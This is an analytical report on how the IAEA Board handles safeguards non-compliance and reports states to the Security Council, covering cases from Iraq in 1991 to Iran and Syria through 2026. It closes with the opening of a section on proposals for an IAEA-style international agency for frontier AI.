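The Secretariat can withhold its assurance about Norland year after year without anything else happening. To report Norland to the Security Council for breaking its agreement, the Board of Governors must act under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. It has reported six states under that article, starting with Iraq in 1991.

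### Article XII.C step by step

Goldschmidt breaks the procedure into five steps:

1. The inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. The Board calls on the state to put it right "forthwith".
5. The Board reports the non-compliance to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

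The Board can take the last three steps in one resolution or spread them over months, because the Statute sets no deadline for the report. If the state does not correct the problem within a "reasonable time", the Board can use the agency's own sanctions.

The Board can find non-compliance even if the Director General's report doesn't use that word. In 2003 and 2004 ElBaradei told the Board that Iran and Libya had breached their "obligation to comply" with their safeguards agreements. Iran later argued that the inspectors had never found non-compliance, so the Board had no legal basis for reporting Iran to the Security Council. Goldschmidt replies that the Board reported Libya based on the same wording, and that breaching an "obligation to comply" means the same thing as non-compliance. He is surely right, because otherwise a Director General could prevent the Board from acting by choosing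 a different word.

The Statute also requires the Agency, under Article III.B.4, to notify the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence, even without a finding of non-compliance. The Board cited both articles when it ruled against Iran in 2005.

### When the Board cannot rule out diversion

Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 lets the Board act without proving that Norland broke a particular rule. The Board "may" make the reports described in Article XII.C if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. It must first consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give Norland every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

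Suppose two tonnes of Norland's uranium are missing and inspectors can look everywhere except the locked storage hall. If Norland's facility attachment does not list the hall, keeping it locked may not be a breach. The Board could still report that it cannot rule out diversion.

The negotiators included this option because they doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion. Carlson (2022), in *Reflections on the meaning of "diversion" and "non-compliance"*, draws on American participants' review of the negotiations. He concludes that "may" was included to let the Board act on strong suspicion, not to give it a choice about reporting once it had found non-compliance.

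Fisher and Mayhew think paragraph 19 leaves the Board more discretion. The Secretariat's draft mentioned compliance, and governments had the reference removed. They also point out that inspectors may be unable to verify material in a war zone, so the Board could report an innocent state if it applied the paragraph mechanically. The two readings differ less in practice, since Carlson also expects the Board to consider why material could not be verified before it makes a finding.

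### Must the Board report every breach?

Ford takes the strictest position, treating non-compliance as a factual question for the inspectors. He argues that once they report a breach, the Board "shall" report it to the Security Council, and that the breach still exists even if governments decline to vote on it. The wording of Article XII.C gives him some support, because it makes the inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance".

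But under the same article, the Board must seek a remedy for any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". Those words would have little purpose if the inspectors had already decided whether non-compliance had occurred. Goldschmidt accepts that the Board may decide the circumstances do not warrant a finding, though he thinks it has used this freedom badly. He says the Board must report any finding it does make.

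Carlson counts only a material breach as non-compliance, meaning a violation of something essential to the agreement's purpose, because only a serious breach would deserve the Security Council's attention. If a state has failed to declare nuclear material, he would presume that it may be hiding a diversion and leave it to the state to show otherwise. Carlson's position seems the most workable of the three, although it depends on the Board applying the same threshold to every state.

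The Board's handling of Iran does not fit Ford's reading. In October 2003 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany went to Tehran, where Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol. Iran understood that, in return, the three would not seek a referral to the Security Council. ElBaradei's report that November was damning, but the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. Even then, it put off deciding on the "timing and content" of its report, and it did not report Iran until February 2006.

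Ford calls the agency "disgracefully slow". The delay in reporting Iran did gain a suspension of enrichment, with interruptions, and wider inspections for about two years. There is no way to know whether reporting Iran at once would have lost both or brought a firmer response while its programme was still small.

The Board has followed a weaker version of the rule, eventually reporting every state it formally found in non-compliance. It reported Iran a second time fifteen months after a new finding in June 2025. Governments that want to keep a case away from the Security Council therefore try to prevent the finding.

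### Six states and what the Security Council did

| State | Board's decision | Security Council's response |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Resolution of 18 July 1991 | Condemned the breach in August 1991 and demanded a halt to almost all nuclear activity |
| Romania | Reported in 1992 for information | No action |
| North Korea | 1 April 1993: 28 for, 2 against, 4 abstaining | Called on it to comply in May 1993, without sanctions |
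| Libya | 10 March 2004: adopted without a vote | Welcomed its cooperation in April 2004 |
| Iran | Finding, 24 September 2005: 22 for, 1 against, 12 abstaining. Report, 4 February 2006: 27 for, 3 against, 5 abstaining | Demanded a suspension of enrichment in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December |
| Syria | 9 June 2011: 17 for, 6 against, 11 abstaining | No action |

Iraq had just lost a war and was already under sanctions, so we can learn little from its case about what a Board report can achieve by itself. Of the other five, only Iran faced sanctions soon after the Board reported it. The Council did not impose sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear programme until October 2006, after the country had tested a weapon.

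Of the states that went on to cooperate, Libya had committed the most serious violations. It had worked secretly on uranium enrichment and obtained documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. These activities came to light in 2003 during talks with the United States and Britain about giving up the programme. The Board found Libya in non-compliance but reported the finding to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and commended Libya for the corrective steps it had taken.

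Libya was soon better off. The United States lifted sanctions and took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism, France agreed to work with it on civilian nuclear energy, and in January 2008 Libya took an elected seat on the Security Council. In 2009 Goldschmidt used the case to argue that a report need not be a punishment. The argument was good at the time, but two years later NATO helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and other governments had reason to wonder whether he had been wise to disarm.

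### South Korea and Egypt

South Korea reported its own violations in 2004. Scientists at a state research institute in Daejeon had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77%. In the early 1980s, others had separated roughly 0.7 grams of plutonium. South Korea had also made uranium metal without declaring it, and had not given the agency design information for the enrichment equipment. ElBaradei called these failures "a matter of serious concern".

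The Board discussed the case on 26 November 2004 but adopted no resolution. It endorsed a summary in which its chair repeated ElBaradei's concern, welcomed South Korea's cooperation, and noted that the quantities were not significant and that the experiments did not seem to have continued. South Korean officials had lobbied hard, insisting that the government had neither known of nor authorised the experiments.

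Goldschmidt thinks politics also played a large part. The Board had not yet made a formal finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse. South Korea was also taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and a referral would have embarrassed it.

Egypt's case reached the Board the following February. The agency had found published documents that pointed to undeclared work, and then uncovered many omissions. Besides the uranium compound and fuel rods already described, Egypt had not declared 3 kg of uranium metal and 9.5 kg of thorium compounds. Its scientists had irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium in reactors and dissolved them in three undeclared laboratories. Egypt had also failed to provide design information for two facilities, including a pilot plant for chemical processing.

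ElBaradei called the repeated failures "a matter of concern" but did not use the word "serious". The Board again adopted no resolution, and it did not ask for the report to be published, although it had done so for South Korea's. Members seem to have given weight to Egypt's cooperation, the small quantities, the age of some of the work, and the fact that Egyptian scientists had published part of it.

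Goldschmidt rejects these reasons. Some of the experiments had continued until about the time the agency began investigating. If publication excused a failure to declare, a state could protect any secret project by publishing a paper on part of it. He also compares the quantities with the only 1.6 kg of uranium gas that Iran had used to test centrifuges, which nobody on the Board had called trivial.

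These two countries differed from Iran in that the agency found no sign of military involvement and no policy of concealment in either. Carlson attributes such failures to problems like poor training and regulators who lacked independence. By 2007 the Secretariat had concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

The Board reported Romania to the Security Council but not South Korea, although Romania had also come forward voluntarily and its 100 milligrams of plutonium were roughly a seventh of South Korea's amount. The most obvious difference is that Romania's new government wanted the case exposed, while South Korea's government wanted it handled within the IAEA.

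To repair the precedent, Goldschmidt proposed that the Board find both South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance after the fact and report them for information only, as it had with Libya. He also wanted it to treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General said otherwise. The Secretariat might then hide awkward findings in its confidential yearly report. Goldschmidt doubts it would, because the staff would look very bad if a case they had played down turned out to be a weapons programme. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, would rather have the Board take full responsibility for these judgements.

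### Syria, 2011 to 2026

After Amano reported that the bombed building at Dair Alzour was very likely a reactor, the United States and twelve other countries drafted a resolution stating that Syria's secret construction of the reactor and its failure to provide design information under Code 3.1 "constitute non-compliance" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2011). Eighteen months earlier, the Board had described Iran's silence about Fordow only as "inconsistent with" the same code. Syria had hidden its reactor more thoroughly and obstructed inspectors for three years, but the Board never explained what distinguishes non-compliance from conduct "inconsistent with" the code.

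The resolution reporting Syria to the Security Council passed on 9 June 2011 with the support of fewer than half of the Board's members. Seventeen voted for it, 6 voted against, 11 abstained and one was absent, according to KUNC's *Syria Nuclear Probe Heads To U.N. Security Council* (2011). Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against, and the abstainers included Argentina, Brazil, India and South Africa, according to diplomats cited in Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*.

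*The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) records that supporters of reporting Syria to the Security Council said the credibility of safeguards was at stake after nearly four years of Syrian defiance. Russia's main objection was that a reactor Israel had already destroyed could not threaten international peace. That is a fair point about the building, but a reactor close to completion needs tonnes of uranium fuel, and nobody outside Syria knew where that uranium was.

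The UN Secretary-General forwarded the Board's resolution to the Security Council a week later, and the Council took no action. By then, civil war was beginning in Syria. Inspectors made little progress until 2024, when Bashar al-Assad's government let them take samples at three places connected with Dair Alzour. The samples contained processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025).

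Rebels overthrew Assad that December. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised the agency unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 his government told the agency in a letter about a site that no inspector had known of (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Grossi went there in August with inspectors, who had to "tear down walls" to reach what was inside (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

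They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, roughly seven significant quantities, with 55 tonnes of it already in fuel rods. At Dair Alzour, excavation uncovered cooling equipment of the kind a reactor needs. Grossi said the reactor's design would have been very efficient at producing material for weapons. The agency now has cameras at the uranium store, and Syria says it will keep the material.

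On 9 September 2026 the Board ended the 2011 finding in a consensus resolution proposed by Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* reports that under the resolution Syria "remains bound" by its safeguards agreement and Grossi must keep the Board informed about the continuing work. In *Syria*, Britain's representative, Farrey (2026), supported closing the case but asked Syria to adopt an Additional Protocol and said her government still wanted to know where the uranium came from.

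Farrey also said the outcome showed that the non-proliferation regime could settle even the oldest cases when states cooperate. She is partly right. The inspectors' 2011 judgement proved correct, and by keeping the case open for fifteen years, the Board gave the new government a reason to resolve it. But the uranium stayed hidden until a revolution removed the people who had concealed it.

### The agency's own sanctions

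The Board can end the agency's assistance to a non-compliant state, recall what the agency supplied, and seek to suspend the state's membership rights. It can also direct member states to cut off their own assistance.

These powers would suit an agency that supplied much of the world's nuclear material. The IAEA has little to take back, because most states bought their reactors and fuel directly from other countries. Cutting off the IAEA's assistance hurts patients and farmers more than weapons engineers, and the Board has usually spared medical projects.

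North Korea left the agency within days of losing its non-medical assistance in June 1994. In March 2007 the agency stopped or limited 22 of Iran's 55 or so technical projects, in line with the Security Council's sanctions, but Iran kept installing centrifuges. The General Conference did not suspend the membership rights of any of the six states in the table over their findings of non-compliance. A suspended state would mainly have lost its vote and its chance of a Board seat, and it would have had an excuse to stop cooperating.

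### The veto

The Security Council is free to ignore a report from the Board. To adopt a resolution, it needs votes in favour from nine of its 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. Before imposing binding sanctions, the Council normally decides that the situation threatens international peace, which is a political judgement and not a review of the inspectors' evidence.

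The votes of the Security Council's permanent members on the Board have been a fairly good guide to what the Council does next. China voted against the finding on North Korea in 1993, and the Council imposed no sanctions. Russia and China both opposed the finding on Syria, and the Council did nothing. In September 2005 Russia and China abstained on Iran, which helps to explain why the Board delayed its report. In February 2006 all five permanent members voted to report Iran, and sanctions followed within the year.

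These are only a few cases, and each had other causes. North Korea, for instance, had threatened war. Still, a government with a friend among the Council's five permanent members can reasonably expect a Board finding to damage little more than its reputation. Supporters of a finding also have a reason to weaken their text until Russia and China can accept it, since a unanimous but vague resolution may achieve more in the Council than a strong one that splits the Board.

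### Proposals for automatic consequences

Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council adopt resolutions setting out penalties before anyone knew which state they would apply to. He called the resolutions "generic" because they would name no country. All UN members would have to obey them.

One proposal, which other experts had also recommended, deals with withdrawal from the NPT. If a state gave notice of withdrawal after the Board had found it in non-compliance, its withdrawal would automatically count as a threat to international peace. The state would also have to surrender all material and equipment it had received under its safeguards agreement. Norland could then no longer build up its industry with foreign help, break the rules, and keep what it had received after withdrawing.

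The other rule would require a state that the Board had found in non-compliance, and that was not cooperating fully, to suspend enrichment and reprocessing until it had resolved the problem. This is attractive because a permanent member would have to block the rule before it applied to any particular state. If the rule later applied to a state that the member wanted to protect, undoing it would take a new resolution, which any of the other four permanent members could veto.

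The Council has adopted neither. In Resolution 1887 of September 2009, it declared that cases of non-compliance "shall be brought" to its attention, but that it would then determine whether each one threatened peace. It also promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. The resolution kept the case-by-case discretion that Goldschmidt wanted to remove.

The permanent members probably wanted to stay free to protect an ally or to hold back a referral in exchange for a concession, as the Europeans had done with Iran. Many states without nuclear weapons already resent new obligations that the Council imposes on everyone, and would see an automatic penalty as rewriting their rights under the NPT to leave the treaty and to enrich uranium.

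Automatic penalties might also make the Board more timid. It did not find South Korea or Egypt in non-compliance when a finding would have meant only a report to the Security Council, and it would have had more reason to avoid a finding that could shut down a country's enrichment plants. Goldschmidt's proposal limits this danger by exempting states that cooperate fully. But someone would have to decide whether a state was cooperating fully, and the same governments would argue about that.

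The Council did accept an automatic penalty for one country, Iran. When it endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed that UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of serious violations, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany invoked this "snapback" in August 2025.

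## Iran from 2024 to 2026: what each body decided and what followed

The Board of Governors first found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The deal capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, and Iran began applying the Additional Protocol again. In December 2015 the Board closed its file on Iran's suspected weapons work. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

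### The finding of June 2025

The second finding of non-compliance arose from sites that Iran had never declared. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors used the Additional Protocol to visit Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, the Tehran warehouse that Netanyahu had identified. They found particles of processed uranium at all three, according to IAEA (2025). Iran had cleared a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, years earlier.

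The Board asked Iran for explanations in four resolutions between June 2020 and June 2024. On 21 November 2024 it passed a fifth, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) reprints this resolution, in which the Board asked Grossi for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared material in Iran. Britain, France, Germany and the United States told the Board that the assessment would help it decide whether to make a formal finding.

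The request may have made matters worse. When Grossi visited Tehran the week before the vote, Iran discussed halting the growth of its stock of uranium enriched to 60% and offered to consider accepting four more experienced inspectors. The day after the vote, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, ordered a large number of advanced centrifuges into operation. The stock grew from "well over four" significant quantities that month to more than ten by June 2025. The three European governments had objected, correctly, that a halt would let Iran keep what it already had and start again at any time. But if Iran had kept its word, freezing the stock would still have been better than what followed.

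Grossi delivered the assessment on 31 May 2025. The agency concluded that three of the four sites belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s and that some of the work used undeclared material, according to The Star's *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), from the Washington-based Institute for Science and International Security, identifies the three as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, and adds that the agency had for the first time directly connected all four sites with uranium missing from Iran's accounts.

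In its written reply, Iran said its security services had found further signs that sabotage had contaminated the sites. It also pointed out that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60%, which is true but does not explain the particles.

On 12 June the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate over the undeclared sites since 2019 constituted non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted, which is a separate ground under paragraph 19 of the model agreement. The Board did not yet report Iran to the Security Council. Diplomats said this would take a second resolution, as it had in 2006, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

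The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. The agency asked for immediate access, Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June.

### The strikes and the Cairo agreement

Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned visit and continued until 24 June. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency judged that the attacks had affected eight of Iran's 22 declared facilities: seven that held nuclear material and a reactor still under construction. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

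On 25 June, the day after the attacks ended, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to UN News (2025), and the president signed the law on 2 July. After that, inspections needed approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council. The council approved some, and inspectors returned in late August to Bushehr, a power station that runs on Russian fuel.

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran promised to report on the damaged plants and their uranium "at the earliest possible time". Inspectors would resume visits to undamaged plants, with advance notice, and technical staff would review how safeguards should work at each facility.

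The Cairo agreement worked only for the undamaged sites. By 12 November inspectors had visited four facilities in Tehran and returned to Bushehr, but Iran had refused other visits, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility, according to Russia's representative in Vienna (Ulyanov, *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, 2026). Iran never sent the report on the damaged facilities.

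In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany had started the 30-day snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions. On 26 September the Security Council voted on a draft resolution to extend the existing arrangements by six months (Russian *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the UN Security Council vote*, Iran Watch, 2025). The draft failed, and two days later the sanctions returned as six earlier resolutions came back into force. These resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work. Russia and China maintain that the snapback was invalid and that the Council's measures expired on 18 October 2025.

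On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report every quarter on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions and on its uranium, including the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels". JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions. The same day, Iran told Grossi that the Cairo agreement was terminated.

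The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials had already called the agreement void before the resolution, without formally telling the agency. Mikhail Ulyanov, the Russian representative, nevertheless blames the resolution for wrecking the agreement. Some inspections continued. Inspectors had visited "many" of the undamaged facilities by 19 November, according to Grossi, and they reached the rest over the next three months. The resolution probably ended any remaining chance of a report on the damaged sites, though Iran had shown no sign of preparing one.

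### The second war and the report to the Security Council

On 6 February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% there before the strikes. The agency asked to check the complex, and Iran answered that the tunnels had come under illegal attack. Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification.

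On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and the agency again stopped all inspections. Over the next month, satellite images showed damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, and the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz.

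Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June. On 10 June the Board called on Iran to give complete information on its nuclear material and facilities and to let inspectors verify it, but again held back the report to the Security Council. A week later the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but they did not. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, says the United States broke the memorandum within weeks by resuming its attacks and naval blockade (*Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

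The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member did not vote. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, as they had the finding of June 2025.

| Date | What the Board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | Asked for a comprehensive assessment | 19 | 3 | 12 |
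| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Asked for quarterly reports on the uranium stock and the restored UN resolutions | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the finding and called for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The Security Council discussed Iran the next day but made no progress. The committee that oversees the restored sanctions has no chair or panel of experts, and Britain asked for both. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, replied that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). In October Grossi told the Council that Iran had to grant access immediately (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran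 to grant access* (2026)).

Grossi sent governments his next report on 13 November. Iran had told the agency that it could not even discuss resuming inspections while Trump publicly threatened to attack its nuclear facilities, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back. When the Board met on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

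Iran's position had not changed by 29 November, when Eslami repeated that the agency could not demand inspections of attacked sites as long as it was unwilling to condemn the attacks, according to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026). He added that Iran had no objection in principle to readmitting inspectors everywhere, as before the war.

### What inspectors can and cannot verify

| Subject | What the agency last knew | Position in November 2026 |
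|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Amount, condition and location unknown |
| All enriched uranium | 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | The same |
| Seven damaged facilities that held nuclear material | Inspected until June 2025 | No access and no report from Iran |
| Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant | Declared on 12 June 2025, never inspected | Exact location unknown, and whether it contains nuclear material |
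| Bushehr power station | Inspected regularly | Inspected in June and September 2026 |
| Other undamaged facilities | Inspected until February 2026 | No access |
| Centrifuges and the workshops that make them | Monitored until February 2021 | Numbers unknown |

The uranium enriched to 60% matters most. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, and Grossi has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Iran has already done more than 99% of the work of enriching it to weapons grade, measured roughly by the number of atoms removed. It would still need working centrifuges to finish enriching the uranium, and would then have to build the weapon.

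The material would also be easy to move. The figure of 440.9 kg counts only the uranium. With the fluorine that Iran combined with it to make a gas, the stock weighs about 650 kg, not counting its containers. The Arms Control Association thinks the stock likely survived the June 2025 strikes. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months.

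The Isfahan plant is harder to judge because inspectors have no earlier visit for comparison. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex, but a senior diplomat told Reuters in November that its location and status remained unknown. In February 2026 Iran said the plant had been attacked but did not say whether it held uranium. The plant may be an empty hall or a wreck, but it may also be where Iran could most quickly resume enrichment. The agency's "increasing concern" therefore seems justified, even though the agency has no evidence that the plant is running.

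### Iran's case

Iran argues that the war has made inspections impossible. Najafi cites two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that let a state suspend an obligation when events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. He also points out that the agency withdrew its inspectors "for safety reasons". The argument is strong for a bombed tunnel during an air campaign, because no government could guarantee an inspector's safety there and the safeguards agreement has no provisions for such a situation.

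This argument is much weaker for everything else. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr in June and September 2026, so it can arrange visits between attacks. It could also tell the agency what happened to the uranium without anyone going near a damaged building. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, but nine months later the agency still did not know where the plant was. Eslami's condition, that the IAEA condemn the attacks, has even less to do with impossibility, because a statement would not make any site safer.

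Iran has a better reason for staying silent about its uranium, because an enemy could use the information to choose targets. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained about this in a letter to the agency and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. The complaint is reasonable, because the Board had asked for reports giving the uranium's "locations". These reports go to every Board member, including the United States, and both the Associated Press and Reuters saw the confidential November report on the day it went out.

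There are ways around this problem. States can already keep their most sensitive drawings on their own premises, and in summer 2025 the agency offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns. Inspectors could, for example, confirm the quantity of uranium to the Board without saying where it is stored. The Board would have to accept less detail than it requested in November 2025, and Iran would have to trust the agency's staff with the rest.

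Najafi also calls the Director General's reports "politically influenced". He says that in 25 years of inspections the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material, and that the Board closed the questions about Iran's past activities in December 2015. But the inspectors found the particles at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan after 2015, so the Board had new evidence. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain undeclared material, so it did not depend on showing diversion.

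### The Western case and the Russian and Chinese case

The United States and the three European states argue that Iran's obligations do not depend on its relations with other governments. The questions about the undeclared sites arose six years before the war, and Iran avoided them during long periods of peace. Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, also told the Board on behalf of the four states that no "technical or nuclear safety reason" prevents inspectors from visiting the damaged sites.

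That last point avoids the main difficulty, which is that a site can be free of radiation and structurally sound and still be a target. It is particularly awkward for the United States to demand access to places it has bombed and may bomb again. The European three say they took no part in the strikes, but they sponsored the Board's resolutions with the United States, which did.

In September 2026 Iran, Russia and China made a joint statement to the Board, which Iran's mission in Vienna published as *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026). The three countries call the finding of June 2025 politically motivated and say it "paved the way" for the attacks. Before Iran extends its cooperation, they want guarantees that the attacks will not happen again. Ulyanov had said in June 2026 that the agency had all the access it needed to Iran's declared facilities before June 2025,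 and that governments that wanted to keep it "should not have attacked those facilities".

Ulyanov is mostly right about the declared facilities, although Iran had shut out many of the most experienced enrichment inspectors in 2023. He leaves out the undeclared sites, which were the subject of the finding. He also concedes that the safeguards agreement is legally binding, so Russia is in effect arguing that Iran has a good excuse for not complying with it. Russia's defence of inspected nuclear sites also seems inconsistent with its own occupation of one in Ukraine.

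### How well the inspectors did

Inspectors tracked Iran's declared uranium very well until the bombing. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The agency calculated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records, because Iran kept enriching until the day before the attack. Inspectors have followed such dangerous material this closely in few countries, and they lost track of it once the strikes began.

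The record on undeclared work is less impressive. The agency proved that Iran had used undeclared uranium, but only some 15 years or more after the main programme ended. Israeli information led it to the warehouse, and it relied on the Additional Protocol for all three visits. If Iran had stopped applying the Protocol in 2018 instead of 2021, the agency might never have obtained the samples on which the Board's finding largely rests.

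Satellite images are now the IAEA's main source of information on the damaged sites. They can show trucks outside a tunnel, but not whether the trucks are carrying uranium or rubble.

### Whether the Board acted at the right time

The Board found Iran in non-compliance about six years after the agency raised its questions, and took another 15 months to report it. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), the four sponsors' statement introducing the September resolution, calls the report a "mandatory obligation" and then lists five meetings at which the Board put it off. The report can be mandatory and still be postponed repeatedly because the Statute sets no deadline, and this gives governments a great deal of room to bargain.

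The Board's delay in reporting Iran to the Security Council helped get inspectors back into the undamaged sites in autumn 2025, but it achieved very little after that. By September 2026 the report could trigger almost nothing, because the old sanctions had already returned a year earlier and Russia and China could veto new ones. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calling the report "an exercise in futility". Reporting Iran in June 2025 would probably not have changed the Council's response either, since Russia and China already opposed the finding.

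The best argument for the report is that if the Board had never made it, other governments could have expected to escape a report by refusing to cooperate for long enough.

The finding came a day before the first Israeli strikes, and Ulyanov says Israel used it to justify them. It is very unlikely to have caused them, because a campaign of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare. But the timing could still make governments afraid to vote for a finding that might become a pretext for war. There is little sign of this in the voting so far, as support for the resolutions on Iran rose from 19 votes in June 2025 to 23 in September 2026. The Board had the same 35 members for the last two votes, so at least two governments that had not supported the earlier resolution, in June, backed the harsher one in September.

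### No protection for inspected sites

Iran's declared plants were under safeguards when Israel and the United States bombed them. The safeguards agreement requires Iran to accept inspectors but includes no promise of protection from attack. The General Conference has passed resolutions describing any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of international law and the agency's Statute, and Grossi read from them to the Board on 13 June 2025. He said such facilities must never be attacked. But the resolutions set no penalty, the United States can veto action in the Security Council, and Israel has never joined the NPT.

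Nuclear power stations are also at risk. In May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant had to use backup diesel generators, according to IAEA (2026). The Emirates has no dispute with inspectors, and the IAEA has drawn the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities.

A government like Norland's would have to take this into account when deciding whether to declare a new enrichment plant. If it declares the plant, the location and layout go into files that enemies will try to get hold of. Iran announced its Isfahan plant without giving the agency an exact location, which may be an early example of this reasoning. But secrecy is a poor defence, since an exile group exposed Natanz before Iran had declared it, and a hidden plant, once discovered, would give an enemy a much better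 excuse to attack than a declared one.

The strikes also left the attackers knowing less about the danger they wanted to remove. Before 13 June 2025, inspectors knew how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran had and could check it every month. Since then, Iran has lost most of its known enrichment capacity, which makes a bomb harder to produce, but nobody outside Iran can confirm where the uranium is. Iran wants a guarantee against further attacks before it will let anyone check, and neither Grossi nor the Board can give one.

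## Proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA

Academics, company leaders and UN officials have proposed an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) modelled on the IAEA, but governments have not created one. Most of the proposals cover "frontier" AI, the largest and most capable models. A training run for such a model may occupy thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for months. Researchers measure the size of a run by the number of calculations it takes, and call this calculating power "compute". Several proposals treat compute roughly as the IAEA treats uranium, because the chips that supply it are physical, expensive and possible to count.

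### The suggestions of 2023

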